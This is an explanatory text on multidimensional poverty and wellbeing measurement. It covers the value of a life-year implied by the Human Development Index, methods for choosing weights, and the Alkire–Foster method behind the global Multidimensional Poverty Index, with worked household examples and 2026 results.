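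The woman is better off only in the first row. Lowering β puts the man ahead because his achievements are more even. In the last row, nothing about either of them has changed, but he overtakes her because other people have become poorer and less healthy. This changes the medians and therefore how much income a year of life is worth.

The weights are equal in the first, second and last rows, yet the price of a year ranges from $11 to $40. Knowing that an index gives equal weight to income and health is therefore not enough to tell how it trades one against the other.

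An advantage of the geometric mean is that using the new medians in the second row would raise both scores in the same proportion, so the man would stay ahead by the same ratio. Its drawback is that a zero in any dimension makes the whole score zero. In an index that included years of schooling, a well-fed woman and a starving one would both score zero if neither had gone to school.

### The price of a year of life in the Human Development Index

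The Human Development Index combines life expectancy, education and income per person, with equal weights. Until 2010 it was an arithmetic mean, with income in logarithms. The 2005 *Human Development Report* said that gains in income or education cannot compensate for losses in life expectancy, but the index in the same report allowed such compensation. In 2010 the United Nations Development Programme switched to the geometric mean, so that the three dimensions would no longer be perfect substitutes.

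As a side effect, the switch made the index place a very low monetary value on a year of life in poor countries. In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, Ravallion (2011) calculated how much extra income per person would keep a country's score constant if its life expectancy fell by a year. Zimbabwe, the poorest country in the data, needed only $0.51, or less than 0.3 percent of average income, so any larger gain would have raised its score despite the lost year of life. The figure was $5.51 for Liberia and about $9,000 for the richest countries.

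The trade-off formula shows where these prices come from. Let y be average income, L life expectancy, and y₀ and L₀ the lower bounds that the index subtracts. With equal weights and β = 0, the price of a year of life is

y × ln(y/y₀) / (L − L₀)

When a country's income is close to the lower bound, the logarithm is close to zero, and so is the income value of a year of life. Under the old arithmetic mean, the last factor of the trade-off dropped out, so a year of life was worth the same share of income in every country. The new mean lowered the value of a year of life in all but eight of 169 countries.

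The price of a year of life in the poorest countries is also very sensitive to the lower bound for income. Suppose a country has an average income of $200 and a life expectancy 30 years above the minimum. If the lower bound for income is $190, a year of life is worth 34 cents. If the bound is $100, it is worth $4.62, more than 13 times as much.

Francisco Rodríguez defended the new index by denying that implied money values were relevant to it. Ravallion (2010) pointed out in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* that Rodríguez also agreed that the old index was deficient because it assumed constant trade-offs. These positions are hard to reconcile, because if trade-offs were a reason to change the old formula, they are also a reason to examine the new one.

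A better defence is that dollar prices exaggerate the difference, because a dollar means more to a poor person. They do, but even as a share of income, the price of an extra year of life rises from under 0.3 percent in Zimbabwe to about 10 percent in rich countries. Another possible defence is that an extra year is worth more when the person can do more with it. Fleurbaey and Ponthiere, in *The Value of a Life-Year and the Intuition of Universality*, contrast this intuition with the opposing one that a year of life has the same value everywhere. Even someone who accepts the first intuition would struggle to justify a price 17,000 times higher in the richest country than in the poorest, when income is only 460 times higher.

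By contrast, the new Human Development Index may give schooling too much weight. Ravallion (2012), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, found that it values an extra year of schooling at many times what that year adds to earnings. This is less troubling, since people may value education for reasons other than earnings.

Ravallion proposed replacing the Human Development Index with one developed by the economist Satya Chakravarty. *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* grants that Chakravarty's indices have more sensible trade-offs, but argues that the Human Development Index ranks countries more sensibly. So a researcher who checks only the trade-offs may choose an index whose rankings she finds hard to believe.

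### Where weights come from

Equal weights are the most common choice. Some researchers use them because they think the dimensions matter equally, and others because they see no reliable way to choose different weights. The second reason doesn't justify equal weights, because they aren't neutral. Like any weights, they determine how much gain in one dimension offsets a loss in another. Their effect also depends on how the researcher divides up the dimensions. If she splits health into nutrition and mortality, keeps education whole and gives each item the same weight, health gets two thirds of the total.

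Another method bases the weights on how common each deprivation is. The economists Meghnad Desai and Anup Shah weighted each dimension by the share of people who are not deprived in it, on the assumption that people feel a lack more keenly when most others don't share it. An advantage is that lacking a luxury such as caviar counts for almost nothing, because hardly anybody has it. But if hunger spreads from 10 percent of a population to 60 percent, its weight before rescaling falls from 0.9 to 0.4, so each hungry person counts as less deprived because more people are hungry. Other researchers have instead given less weight to risks that fewer people face.

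A researcher who worries about imposing her own values can give each person the weights that make that person's score as high as possible, perhaps with a minimum weight for each dimension. Economists first used this "benefit of the doubt" method to compare how well countries' economies were performing. The method assumes that people do best at what they value most, but they may only be doing best at what is easiest for them. It seems unsuitable for measuring deprivation, because an undernourished girl who reads well would be scored mainly on her reading, and her score would hide her undernourishment.

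Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the indicators that varies most from person to person. Researchers often use it to avoid counting the same thing twice when indicators are closely correlated. Using it to set weights assumes that the indicators that best summarise the differences between people also matter most, but this is not guaranteed. An important dimension that is unrelated to the others gets a low weight, and a weight can even be negative. When Decancq and Lugo applied the technique to the woman and man above, income and health got weights of equal size and opposite sign, so living longer lowered a person's score. This result accurately reflected the data, in which the richer person was less healthy. Decancq and Lugo object more generally, following David Hume, that we cannot infer what is worth having from facts about who has what.

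Data on life satisfaction contain at least some information about what people care about. A researcher can ask many people how satisfied they are, estimate how much each dimension adds to satisfaction on average, and use the estimates as weights. Schokkaert, who proposed this, would leave out individual differences such as temperament, so a disabled man's cheerfulness would not raise his score. But if disabled people in general have learned to expect less, mobility will still get too little weight. The estimates are also imprecise when the dimensions are closely correlated. The researcher must also decide which influences on satisfaction belong in the index and which, such as religious belief, she should only control for.

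Economists sometimes suggest using prices as weights. In Oxfam's *The co-creator of the UN’s new Multidimensional Poverty Index*, one of the index's creators replied to Ravallion that illness, death and illiteracy may have no prices, and that giving them a weight of zero doesn't seem right either. Researchers have estimated what people will pay for longer life, but these estimates depend on what people can afford.

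### Asking experts and the public

Many researchers instead ask people directly. In one common exercise, each expert divides a fixed budget of points among the dimensions. Twenty-seven experts did something like this for an index of active citizenship that the European Commission sponsored. Another 400 German experts from varied backgrounds did it for indicators of air pollution, and their results were very consistent.

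The economists Shyamal Chowdhury and Lyn Squire conducted an electronic survey asking development researchers around the world to rate each component of the Human Development Index from zero to ten. The average weights were not statistically different from equal weights. This gives equal weighting some support, though averages can be equal even when experts disagree sharply. The survey also reflects the views of development researchers, not those of the people whose lives the index describes.

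Alkire quotes Sen's view that public discussion should produce a reasoned "consensus" on the weights, or at least on a range of them. She also notes that statisticians have long used imperfect weights in national income, where market prices can misstate the value of environmental damage and do not exist for unpaid childcare. They revise their methods as they find errors, and she suggests doing the same for capabilities. This is a sensible way to improve weights over time, but researchers still need a way to choose the initial ones.

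Researchers can set weights by surveying the public instead of relying on experts. The sociologist Björn Halleröd weighted each item on a list of possessions and activities by the share of Swedes who called it a necessity. In 2007 the Eurobarometer, a regular European Union survey, asked a similar question. Researchers who used the answers as weights found that the weights made little difference to how countries ranked. In the Maldives, a household survey asked a random sample of people to rank the dimensions of living standards by importance, and two economists turned the average ranking into weights.

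All these surveys ask how important something is, but the weights in the general index depend on how much of one thing makes up for how much of another. A woman who says that health matters more than income hasn't said whether she would give up $10 or $1,000 for another year of life. Her answer can't settle the weights until someone has chosen the transformations and β, which surveys rarely explain to respondents.

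### Four sets of weights in Malawi

Greco (2016), in *Setting the Weights*, tested how much the weighting method matters for comparing individuals. She interviewed 258 women in Mchinji, a mostly rural district of Malawi, using an index of 72 variables in six dimensions, based on what local women had said made a good life. She combined the same answers in four ways.

| Dimension | Equal | Focus groups | Survey ranking |
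|---|---|---|---|
| Physical strength | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| Household wellbeing | 0.17 | 0.94 | 0.19 |
| Community relations | 0.17 | 0.94 | 0.14 |
| Happiness | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.05 |
| Inner wellbeing | 0.17 | 0.87 | 0.24 |
| Economic security | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.10 |

The focus groups discussed each dimension and gave it up to ten beans. Their weights don't add up to 1, but only the proportions matter. In the survey, each woman ranked the six dimensions. The fourth method, principal component analysis, gave each variable its own weight, with the largest going to the ability to cope with shocks.

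| Compared with equal weights | Focus groups | Survey ranking | Principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation (Kendall's tau) | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Women who stay in the same fifth of the ranking | 100% | 73% | 55% |

Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 0.70 therefore means that about 85 percent of pairs keep their order. Yet at that tau, nearly half the women moved into a different fifth of the ranking. Greco also classed women as worse off if they scored below 60 percent of the median. Weights from principal components left out 44 percent of the women whom equal weights put in this group.

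Greco prefers the focus groups because they come closest to the public discussion that Sen recommends, and she suggests equal weights as a good substitute when time is short. The near-perfect agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence for this substitution than it seems, because the groups had no fixed budget of beans. They could give every dimension ten beans, and some did. When people don't have to choose between dimensions, they will tend to produce nearly equal weights even if they think some dimensions matter more.

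The survey made the women rank the six dimensions, but the weighting method then discarded most of that information. It gave the top dimension 6/21 of the weight, the next 5/21, and so on down to 1/21. Physical strength, ranked first, would have received six times the weight of happiness, ranked last, whether the women were almost unanimous or almost evenly divided. The women also found the ranking hard because they considered all six dimensions important.

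Greco's choice of what to measure affected the women's rankings more than her choice of weights. When she ranked them by household assets instead, only 35 percent stayed in the same fifth as under the equally weighted index.

### Do rankings survive a change of weights?

A researcher can apply Sen's intersection approach to an index too. If she doesn't limit the weights, very few rankings may hold under all of them. Decancq and Lugo describe a study of quality of life in 329 American metropolitan areas, in which 134 could come first under some set of weights, 150 could come last, and 59 could come either first or last.

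Alkire and Santos (2013), in *Robustness and Scope of the MPI*, tested how much country rankings on the global Multidimensional Poverty Index depend on its weights. The index gives equal weight to health, education and living standards. They recalculated it three times for 104 countries, each time giving a different dimension half the weight and the other two a quarter each. The rank correlations with the original were between 0.89 and 0.93, and 88.7 percent of country pairs kept their order under all four weightings.

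This is good evidence that the broad ranking of countries doesn't depend on the precise weights. But many of those pairs are countries as far apart as Niger and Slovenia, whose order hardly any weights would reverse. The order was less stable among countries with poorer data. For those that relied on the World Health Survey, the lowest rank correlation was 0.64, compared with 0.91 for the rest.

Comparisons between individuals are more sensitive to the choice of weights. Alkire, Kanagaratnam and colleagues (2019), in *Sensitivity Analyses in Poverty Measurement*, tried 231 sets of weights, including 21 that they considered plausible because each of the three dimensions got between 25 and 50 percent. Besides ranking regions, they checked whether the same people counted as poor under different weights. To compare two sets, they used the Jaccard coefficient, which is the number of people who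 are poor under both sets divided by the number who are poor under at least one.

In about a tenth of the combinations of country and plausible weights, the coefficient was 0.55 or lower. Suppose two sets of weights each classify 20 people in a village as poor. With a coefficient of 0.55, only about 14 people are on both lists. The poverty rate is the same under both sets of weights, so it doesn't reveal that about six people on each list are missing from the other. In Niger the coefficient stayed near 0.95, but mainly because about nine people in ten were poor in any case.

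Leaving out an indicator can matter as much as changing the weights. When Alkire, Kanagaratnam and colleagues removed one of the six living-standard indicators and shared its weight among the other five, the coefficient often fell to between 0.6 and 0.8. Changing the weights usually had that large an effect only when they were made very unequal. Removing cooking fuel, housing or sanitation tended to have the biggest effect. Critics of the index have nevertheless argued much more about its weights.

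## Counting deprivations: the Alkire–Foster method and the global Multidimensional Poverty Index

The weights in the global Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI) are easier to interpret than those in the Human Development Index. The MPI uses only whether a person falls below a cutoff in each indicator, not how much the person has, so its weights don't set how many dollars make up for a lost year of life. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) and the Oxford Poverty and Human Development Initiative, a research centre at the University of Oxford, launched the index in 2010. *Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement* (Alkire and Foster, 2009) sets out the method behind it.

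### Two kinds of cutoff

A researcher who uses the Alkire–Foster method takes six steps:

1. Choose the indicators.
2. Set a deprivation cutoff for each indicator, and mark each person 1 if they fall below it and 0 if they don't.
3. Give each indicator a weight, so that the weights add up to 1. A person's deprivation score is the sum of the weights of the indicators in which they are deprived.
4. Choose a poverty cutoff, k. Anyone whose deprivation score is at least k is poor.
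5. Replace the score of everyone who is not poor with zero.
6. Average the scores over the whole population.

If q of n people are poor and their scores add up to S, the result is S/n. We can also write this as

S/n = (q/n) × (S/q) = H × A

where H is the share of people who are poor and A, the intensity of poverty, is the average score among them.

The data on every indicator must cover the same people. Suppose half the people in each of two villages have no clean water and half cannot read. In one village the same people have both deprivations, while in the other everyone has exactly one. Separate statistics on water and literacy would be the same in both villages, but the deprivation scores would differ.

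Marking people 1 or 0 also lets the researcher use data that only rank categories. A survey might sort households into those with no toilet, a shared latrine, a private latrine or a flush toilet. She could number these 1, 2, 3 and 4, or 1, 5, 6 and 100, and an average would depend on which numbers she picked. But if the deprivation cutoff is a private latrine, a household that shares one is deprived under either numbering. The drawback is that a person just below a cutoff counts the same as someone far below it.

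### How many deprivations make a person poor?

Before Alkire and Foster, most researchers who measured poverty in several dimensions used the union rule, under which a person is poor if they are deprived in at least one dimension. This makes sense if a person needs enough in every dimension to avoid poverty. The opposite extreme is the intersection rule, under which a person is poor only if they are deprived in every dimension.

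The union and intersection rules both become implausible as the list of indicators grows. Suppose that 10 percent of people are deprived in each of ten indicators, and that the deprivations are unrelated. The union rule would class 65 percent of the population as poor, and the intersection rule about one person in ten billion. Requiring at least three deprivations would class 7 percent as poor. Real deprivations tend to occur together, so the actual gap is smaller. Alkire and Foster still object that the union rule counts many people whom hardly anyone would call poor, including some whose one deprivation has nothing to do with poverty, and that the intersection rule excludes a person who is deprived in everything except health.

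Researchers had already used cutoffs between one deprivation and all of them. In *Poor Britain* (1985), Joanna Mack and Stewart Lansley counted people as poor if they lacked at least three of 26 items, and a 2003 report for UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, classified children with two or more deprivations as extremely poor. Alkire and Foster turned this practice into a general method and worked out which principles it satisfies.

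Alkire and Foster apply the deprivation cutoffs before adding anything up, so the undernourished girl's hunger still counts even though she reads well. With equal weights, she and the well-fed boy who cannot read each have a deprivation score of one half. Both are poor if the poverty cutoff is one half or less, and otherwise neither is. The method ranks one child below the other only if the weights differ.

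Nussbaum holds that anyone below any of her thresholds has a claim of justice, so she in effect uses the union rule. A researcher who sets a higher poverty cutoff doesn't necessarily disagree with her. They may want to find the people with the most deprivations, or to avoid counting people who are fasting or whose answers the interviewer recorded wrongly. But the people excluded by the higher cutoff may still have a claim to help.

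*Normative Choices in Measurement Design* describes a theorem that supports counting deprivations. It applies Pattanaik and Xu's result about counting options, in Foster's more general form, to deprivations. The theorem assumes that all deprivations matter equally and that removing the same deprivation from two people never reverses which of them is poorer. Given these assumptions and some weaker conditions, we must rank people by their number of deprivations, while treating everyone below some cutoff as equally free of poverty. The theorem doesn't determine the cutoff, which could be anything from one deprivation to all of them.

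A slightly stronger assumption would leave only the union rule. Suppose the cutoff is three, and one person has three deprivations and another has two, so the first is poorer. If both then get clean water, the first has two deprivations and the second has one, and the method treats them as equal because both are below the cutoff. If we insist that the first person must still be poorer, the cutoff cannot be above one.

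### Ten indicators

The global MPI has three dimensions, each with a third of the weight. UNDP's *Technical note. Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2025) gives these definitions, slightly simplified here:

| Dimension | Indicator | A household is deprived if | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Nutrition | Any child, or adult under 70, is undernourished | 1/6 |
| Health | Child mortality | A child under 18 has died in the past five years | 1/6 |
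| Education | Years of schooling | No member old enough to have finished six years of school has done so | 1/6 |
| Education | School attendance | A child is out of school before the age for completing class 8 | 1/6 |
| Living standards | Electricity | It has none | 1/18 |
| Living standards | Sanitation | It has no adequate toilet, or shares one | 1/18 |
| Living standards | Drinking water | It has no safe source within a 30-minute round trip on foot | 1/18 |
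| Living standards | Housing | The floor, walls or roof are of inadequate materials, such as mud floors | 1/18 |
| Living standards | Cooking fuel | It cooks with dung, wood, charcoal or coal | 1/18 |
| Living standards | Assets | It has no car or truck, and at most one item from a list that includes a radio, telephone, bicycle and refrigerator | 1/18 |

The poverty cutoff is a deprivation score of one third. A household reaches it with two deprivations in health or education, with one of these and three in living standards, or with all six in living standards. People with scores of at least one fifth but below one third are classed as vulnerable to poverty, and those with scores of at least one half are classed as in severe poverty. Everyone in a household gets the same score, which can hide large differences between its members.

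In *The global Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI) 2025*, Alkire, Mishra and colleagues (2025) explain that the three dimensions are weighted equally because they matter about equally for policy. The weight for living standards is split among six indicators and the weight for health between two, so a mud floor, cooking with wood and a lack of electricity together add as much to a household's score as the death of a child. This equivalence is a side effect of the split, and it would be hard to defend as a judgment about how bad each is for a family.

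The weights also change when a survey lacks an indicator, because the other indicators in that dimension share the missing one's weight, as the data website Our World in Data explains. In a country whose survey did not cover nutrition, child mortality would have health's full weight of one third. A family that had lost a child would count as poor there even if it had no other deprivation, while the same family would score only one sixth in a country with complete data.

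### Four households

UNDP illustrates the calculation with an imaginary population of 20 people in four households. In the next table, 1 means that the household is deprived.

| Indicator | Weight | Household 1 (4 people) | Household 2 (7 people) | Household 3 (5 people) | Household 4 (4 people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nutrition | 3/18 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Child mortality | 3/18 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
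| Years of schooling | 3/18 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| School attendance | 3/18 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Electricity | 1/18 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sanitation | 1/18 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Drinking water | 1/18 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Housing | 1/18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cooking fuel | 1/18 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Assets | 1/18 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Deprivation score** | | 4/18 = 22.2% | 13/18 = 72.2% | 7/18 = 38.9% | 9/18 = 50.0% |
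| **Poor?** | | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Sixteen of the 20 people live in poor households, so

H = (7 + 5 + 4) / 20 = 0.80

The intensity is the average score of those 16 people:

A = (7 × 72.2% + 5 × 38.9% + 4 × 50.0%) / 16 = 56.3%

The index is then

MPI = 0.80 × 0.563 = 0.450

If all 20 people were deprived in every indicator, the index would be 1. The poor in this population therefore have 45 percent of the weighted deprivations that the whole population could have.

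Household 1 has lost a child and cooks with wood or a similar fuel, but it counts as vulnerable, not poor. Under the union rule it would be poor too, and the index would rise to 0.494. Under the intersection rule nobody would be poor and the index would be zero.

### Four principles

*The Alkire-Foster Counting Methodology* lists the principles, or axioms, that the method satisfies. The four households illustrate four axioms that are especially important for how governments can use the results.

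The index satisfies **poverty focus**, which means that changes in the lives of people who are not poor don't affect it as long as they don't become poor. The index stays at 0.450 if household 1 gets a gas stove, and also if it loses its electricity, because its score then rises only to 27.8 percent, still below the poverty cutoff. A poverty measure should probably exclude the comforts of the rich, but this one also excludes the loss of electricity by a household that is not rich.

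The index satisfies **dimensional monotonicity**, meaning that it falls if a poor person stops being deprived in one indicator. Connecting household 2 to the electricity grid lowers its score from 72.2 to 66.7 percent and the index from 0.450 to 0.431. The share of people who are poor, H, remains 0.80, so a government that looked only at H would see no benefit.

Intensity can also change how two countries compare. Alkire and colleagues point out that 47.2 percent of people were poor in Tanzania in 2022 and 45.1 percent in Senegal in 2023. But the average poor person had a score of 46.9 percent in Tanzania and 50.2 percent in Senegal. Senegal therefore has the higher index, 0.226 against 0.221.

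A government that wanted to lower the index quickly would still have a reason to help people near the poverty cutoff first. If household 3 gets safe water and its own toilet, its score drops to 27.8 percent, its five members stop being poor, and the index falls by 0.097. Two improvements of the same weight in household 2, which is larger and much more deprived, lower the index by only 0.039. The intensity of poverty can also rise when no one has become more deprived. Helping household 3 raises it from 56.3 to 64.1 percent, because the people who are still poor have higher scores.

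The index is decomposable by group, which means that a population's index is the average of its groups' indices, weighted by the number of people in each group. If households 1 and 2 live in the north and households 3 and 4 in the south, the index is 0.460 for the 11 northerners and 0.438 for the nine southerners. The weighted average is 0.450, the same as the index for the whole population.

**Breakdown by dimension.** The index also equals the sum of the indicators' contributions, where each contribution is the indicator's weight times the share of the population who are both poor and deprived in it. Everyone in the example cooks with a dirty fuel, but only 80 percent are poor, so cooking fuel contributes 0.80 × 1/18, or 0.044. When the contributions are added up within each dimension, health accounts for 29.6 percent of the index, education for 33.3 percent and living standards for about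 37 percent.

Breakdowns like this can be useful even where total poverty is similar. According to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026), Yobe and Sokoto are both among the poorest Nigerian states, but nutrition and child mortality contribute more in Yobe, and water and electricity contribute more in Sokoto. These percentages alone are not enough for a government to decide what to spend money on, because they depend on the weights as well as on people's deprivations, and they don't include the cost of fixing each problem.

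### The October 2026 update

According to UNDP's *2026 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2026), 1.2 billion of the 6.3 billion people in 108 countries, or 18.9 percent, are poor by this measure. About 616 million of them live in sub-Saharan Africa, where more than half the population is poor. More than half of the poor are children. Nearly one child in three is poor, compared with one adult in seven.

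The number of poor people rose for the first time since the index began. UNDP's *MPI 2025 FAQs* (2025) reports that the 2025 edition counted 1.1 billion poor people in 109 countries, or 18.3 percent of the population. The increase was 51.5 million on a like-for-like basis, although the rounded totals suggest 100 million.

Only 13 countries had new surveys. For the other 95, UNDP multiplied the poverty rate from the last survey by a newer population estimate. UNDP's *Global Multidimensional Poverty Rises for First Time Since 2010* (2026) attributes 15.8 million of the increase to this. Nobody observed these 15.8 million people becoming poor. The update could not have detected a fall in those countries' poverty rates since their last surveys, some of which are old. In the 2025 edition, China's figures came from 2014.

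That leaves about 35.7 million, which UNDP attributes to changing poverty rates, demographic shifts and differences in the indicators the surveys covered. The poverty rate fell in Angola and Zambia, but the number of poor people rose because their populations grew faster. Both the rate and the number fell in Egypt, Nepal and Tajikistan.

Nigeria had the largest increase. Measured using only the information its surveys have in common, its poverty rate rose from 33 percent in 2021 to 38.7 percent in 2024, and the number of poor people rose by 17.9 million. This is good evidence that poverty there got worse. But measured using everything in the latest survey, the 2024 rate is 48.7 percent. The two estimates for 2024 differ by about 23 million people, nearly half the global increase.

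Changes in what a survey covers can change the poverty estimates even if people's lives stay the same. For example, one survey might weigh and measure only young children, and the next might also include women. Some households will then be newly counted as deprived in nutrition because they include an undernourished woman who would not have been measured before. UNDP therefore publishes one set of estimates that uses all the available data, to give the best picture of a single year, and a harmonised set for comparing years.

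The harmonised estimates are more encouraging than the global total. Of the 89 countries with suitable data, 33 have at some point halved their MPI within 15 years. In Eswatini, the share of people who are poor fell from 38.7 to 8.0 percent over 15 years.

### The World Bank's measure

The World Bank publishes a similar index, the Multidimensional Poverty Measure, which includes monetary poverty. *April 2026 Update to the Multidimensional Poverty Measure* (Lara Ibarra, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes the measure's six indicators and latest results.

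| | Global MPI | World Bank measure |
|---|---|---|
| Income or consumption | Not included | 1/3: less than $3.00 per person a day |
| Health | 1/3: two indicators | Not included |
| Education | 1/3: two indicators | 1/3: school enrolment and completed primary education |
| Living standards or services | 1/3: six indicators | 1/3: water, sanitation and electricity |
| Poverty cutoff | 1/3 | 1/3 |
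| Share of people who are poor | 18.9% in 108 developing countries | 16.7% in 100 economies |

The $3.00 line allows for differences in prices between countries. Because the monetary indicator has a third of the weight, anyone below the line counts as poor regardless of the other indicators. The World Bank's multidimensional rate can therefore never be lower than its monetary rate, which is 11.2 percent. Another 5.5 percent of people are above the line but are deprived in enough of the other indicators to count as poor. In South Asia, 5.3 percent of people are below the monetary line, but 16.4 percent are poor by the multidimensional measure, mostly because of poor sanitation and low educational attainment.

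The rates of 18.9 and 16.7 percent cover different sets of countries, so the gap between them doesn't show that the World Bank defines poverty more strictly. The World Bank's figures include rich countries in Europe and North America and leave out China, which has no suitable recent data. A comparison would have to use the same countries and years.

UNDP gives two reasons for leaving income out of the global MPI. Including it might count the same hardship twice, since the index's living standards dimension already stands in for economic wellbeing. Income surveys also usually contain no information on health, so researchers often cannot tell whether people who are short of money are also undernourished. The World Bank can combine income with education and services, but only by leaving out health.

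A monetary poverty line also does not account for conversion factors, which affect how well people turn income into things such as good nutrition. UNDP suggests that differences in this ability help explain why monetary and multidimensional poverty rates diverge. But monetary measures can reveal hardship that the ten indicators miss. A family may have a concrete house, a power connection and children in school, and still be unable to afford medicine or a bus fare.

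### How much do the indicators reveal about capabilities?

UNDP acknowledges that some of its indicators measure outputs, such as years of schooling, or inputs, such as cooking fuel, and may not reflect capabilities. Nutrition and school attendance come closest to measuring functionings. Six years of schooling suggests that someone can read but doesn't prove it, because some schools teach very little. A water pipe, an electricity connection and a refrigerator are resources.

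The asset indicator counts a bicycle whether or not its owner can ride it. None of the ten indicators records disability, so a disabled person and a healthy one with the same possessions get the same score. The resource indicators are better evidence of deprivation than of capability. A family with no electricity almost certainly cannot run a refrigerator, but a family with a connection may be unable to pay for the power.

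The index leaves out most of the capabilities on Nussbaum's list. It has no indicator for safety from violence, so a woman whose husband beats her could have a score of zero. It has none for work, so a man who loses his job doesn't become deprived unless his family goes hungry, takes a child out of school or loses something else the index measures. Having the right to vote or criticise the government doesn't affect a person's score.

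These omissions mostly reflect a lack of data. UNDP says that it left out empowerment because some surveys ask women about it but many don't, and because data on men's empowerment and on political freedom are missing. This explanation follows Robeyns's request that researchers distinguish what they consider unimportant from what they cannot measure. But readers who see only the final number won't see that distinction, and the missing items have a weight of zero whatever the reason for leaving them out.

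Even the indicators the index includes don't apply to everyone. For example, suppose a couple over 70 live alone. The nutrition indicator covers only adults under 70, and UNDP assumes that households with nobody eligible are not deprived. It makes the same assumption about child mortality when a household has no woman of reproductive age. The couple also have no school-age children, so their deprivation score can't exceed one half. If either of them finished six years of school, they will count as poor only if they are deprived in all six living-standard indicators, even if they don't have enough to eat.

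Governments can fill some of these gaps with national indices, which apply the same method using their own indicators, weights and cutoffs. In 2009, Mexico became the first country to adopt a multidimensional measure as an official statistic. A national index can include work or safety if the country's survey covers them, but its results are not directly comparable with those of the global MPI or another country's index.

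## Measuring the size of a loss

The global MPI measures how deprived people are at one time, whereas affectedness is how much a decision changes a person's situation. People often treat affectedness as a reason to give someone's interests more or less weight in the decision. Sen touched on this at the end of his 1979 lecture, where he said that we could use an index of basic capabilities as utilitarians use utility, and judge the strength of a claim by how much meeting it would raise the index. If a wheelchair would raise one man's index by 20 points and the same money would raise another's by 5, the first man has the stronger claim. Similarly, someone who would lose 20 points through a decision has more at stake than someone who would lose 5.

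Sen criticised utilitarians for ignoring how badly off people already are, but he also criticised the rule that always favours the worst-off person, because it ignores how much others lose. Suppose two people could have 3 and 2 units of utility. The rule prefers this both to 10 and 1 and to 4 and 1, although the better-off person loses seven units in the first case and only one in the second, and the worse-off person gains one unit in each. The same objection applies if the units measure capability.

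### Levels and differences

To compare losses with an index, we have to compare differences between levels, and a ranking of the levels doesn't show how large those differences are. Suppose that a survey puts people's mobility in four categories: housebound, able to get around their own street, able to get around town, and able to travel anywhere. Paul falls from the top category to the second-highest, and Rosa falls from the second-lowest to the bottom. If we number the categories 1, 2, 3 and 4, they lose the same amount. If we number them 1, 5, 6 and 7, Rosa loses four times as much as Paul, and if we number them 1, 2, 3 and 10, Paul loses seven times as much as Rosa. All three numberings rank people in the same order.

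To compare Paul's loss with Rosa's, we also need a point to mean the same amount for both of them. If we doubled all of Paul's numbers and left Rosa's alone, we would double his loss relative to hers. If we subtracted ten from all of his numbers, his loss would stay the same, even though he would now rank below her. So we could in principle know which of them lost more without knowing which of them is better off. Pattanaik and Xu (2024), in *Multidimensional Well-Being, Deprivation and Inequality*, therefore treat comparing differences in wellbeing as a separate problem from comparing levels.

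Some losses can be compared without numbers. If one family loses its water and electricity and an otherwise identical family loses only its electricity, the first has lost more. But most decisions harm different people in different ways, and we need weights to compare those harms.

### Three losses in the four households

The deprivation score already has weights, so it seems to provide the differences we need. UNDP's four imaginary households illustrate how the MPI would measure losses. Household 1 has four members and a score of 4/18, because it has lost a child and cooks with a dirty fuel. Household 2 has seven members and a score of 13/18.

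If household 1 loses its electricity, the index does not change, because the household's score of 5/18 is still below the poverty cutoff. If it then loses its safe water, its score reaches 6/18, or one third, and its members count as poor. Each of them adds 0.333 to the total that the index averages, so the index rises from 0.450 to 0.517. If household 2 had lost its toilet instead, each of its members would have added only 0.056, and the index would have risen to 0.469.

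All three losses have the same weight, 1/18. The next table compares how much each loss adds per person under the MPI and three other scores.

| Loss | MPI | Score without the poverty cutoff | Squared score, with the cutoff | Squared score, without the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household 1 loses electricity | 0 | 0.056 | 0 | 0.028 |
| Household 1 then loses safe water | 0.333 | 0.056 | 0.111 | 0.034 |
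| Household 2 loses its toilet | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.056 + 0.027 = 0.083 | 0.083 |

The MPI gives these results because it replaces any deprivation score below the poverty cutoff with zero. When household 1 reaches the cutoff, all its existing deprivations enter the index at once, including the death of the child. If the water had failed before the electricity, the loss of water would have counted as 0 and the loss of electricity as 0.333. Neither number is a good measure of what it is like to lose water or electricity.

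This is acceptable in an index designed to find out who is poor and how poor they are, but it makes the MPI a bad measure of how much a decision affects someone. An official who used it to set compensation would pay household 1 nothing for the first loss and six times as much as household 2 for the second.

The obvious remedy is to subtract one uncensored deprivation score from another, as in the third column. Datt (2017), in *Distribution-sensitive multidimensional poverty measures with an application to India*, argues for counting every deprivation even when measuring levels. His opponents reply that some deprivations are chosen or wrongly recorded. Chosen deprivations are mostly not a problem when measuring losses. If a man is fasting both before and after a decision, both scores include the same deprivation, so it cancels out. Recording errors are a bigger problem, because a mistake in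 either survey can look like a loss or hide one.

Even an uncensored score misses any loss that doesn't cross a deprivation cutoff. A family that walks 40 minutes for water already counts as deprived, so its score won't change if the nearest well dries up and the walk becomes three hours. A family that sells its television and refrigerator but keeps a radio and a telephone still isn't counted as deprived in assets. Because the child mortality indicator records only whether any child has died in the past five years, a second child's death wouldn't change household 1's score.

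The MPI can even fall when someone dies, the greatest loss of all. If one of the seven people in household 2 died and nothing else changed, the index would drop from 0.450 to 0.436 because the population would contain one fewer poor person. Anyone measuring losses therefore has to track everyone who was there before the decision, including those who don't survive it.

### Measuring how far people fall

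Alkire and Foster's original method includes versions that record how far below a cutoff a person is. If the cutoff is z and a person has a lower level y, her gap is (z − y)/z. These versions replace the 1 that marks a deprivation with the gap raised to a power α. Suppose the cutoff for nourishment is 60 on a scale of 100, and one woman falls from 58 to 48 while another falls from 30 to 20. With α = 1, each woman's measured deprivation rises by 0.167. With α = 2, the first woman's rises by 0.039 and the second's by 0.194, because squaring gives more weight to larger gaps.

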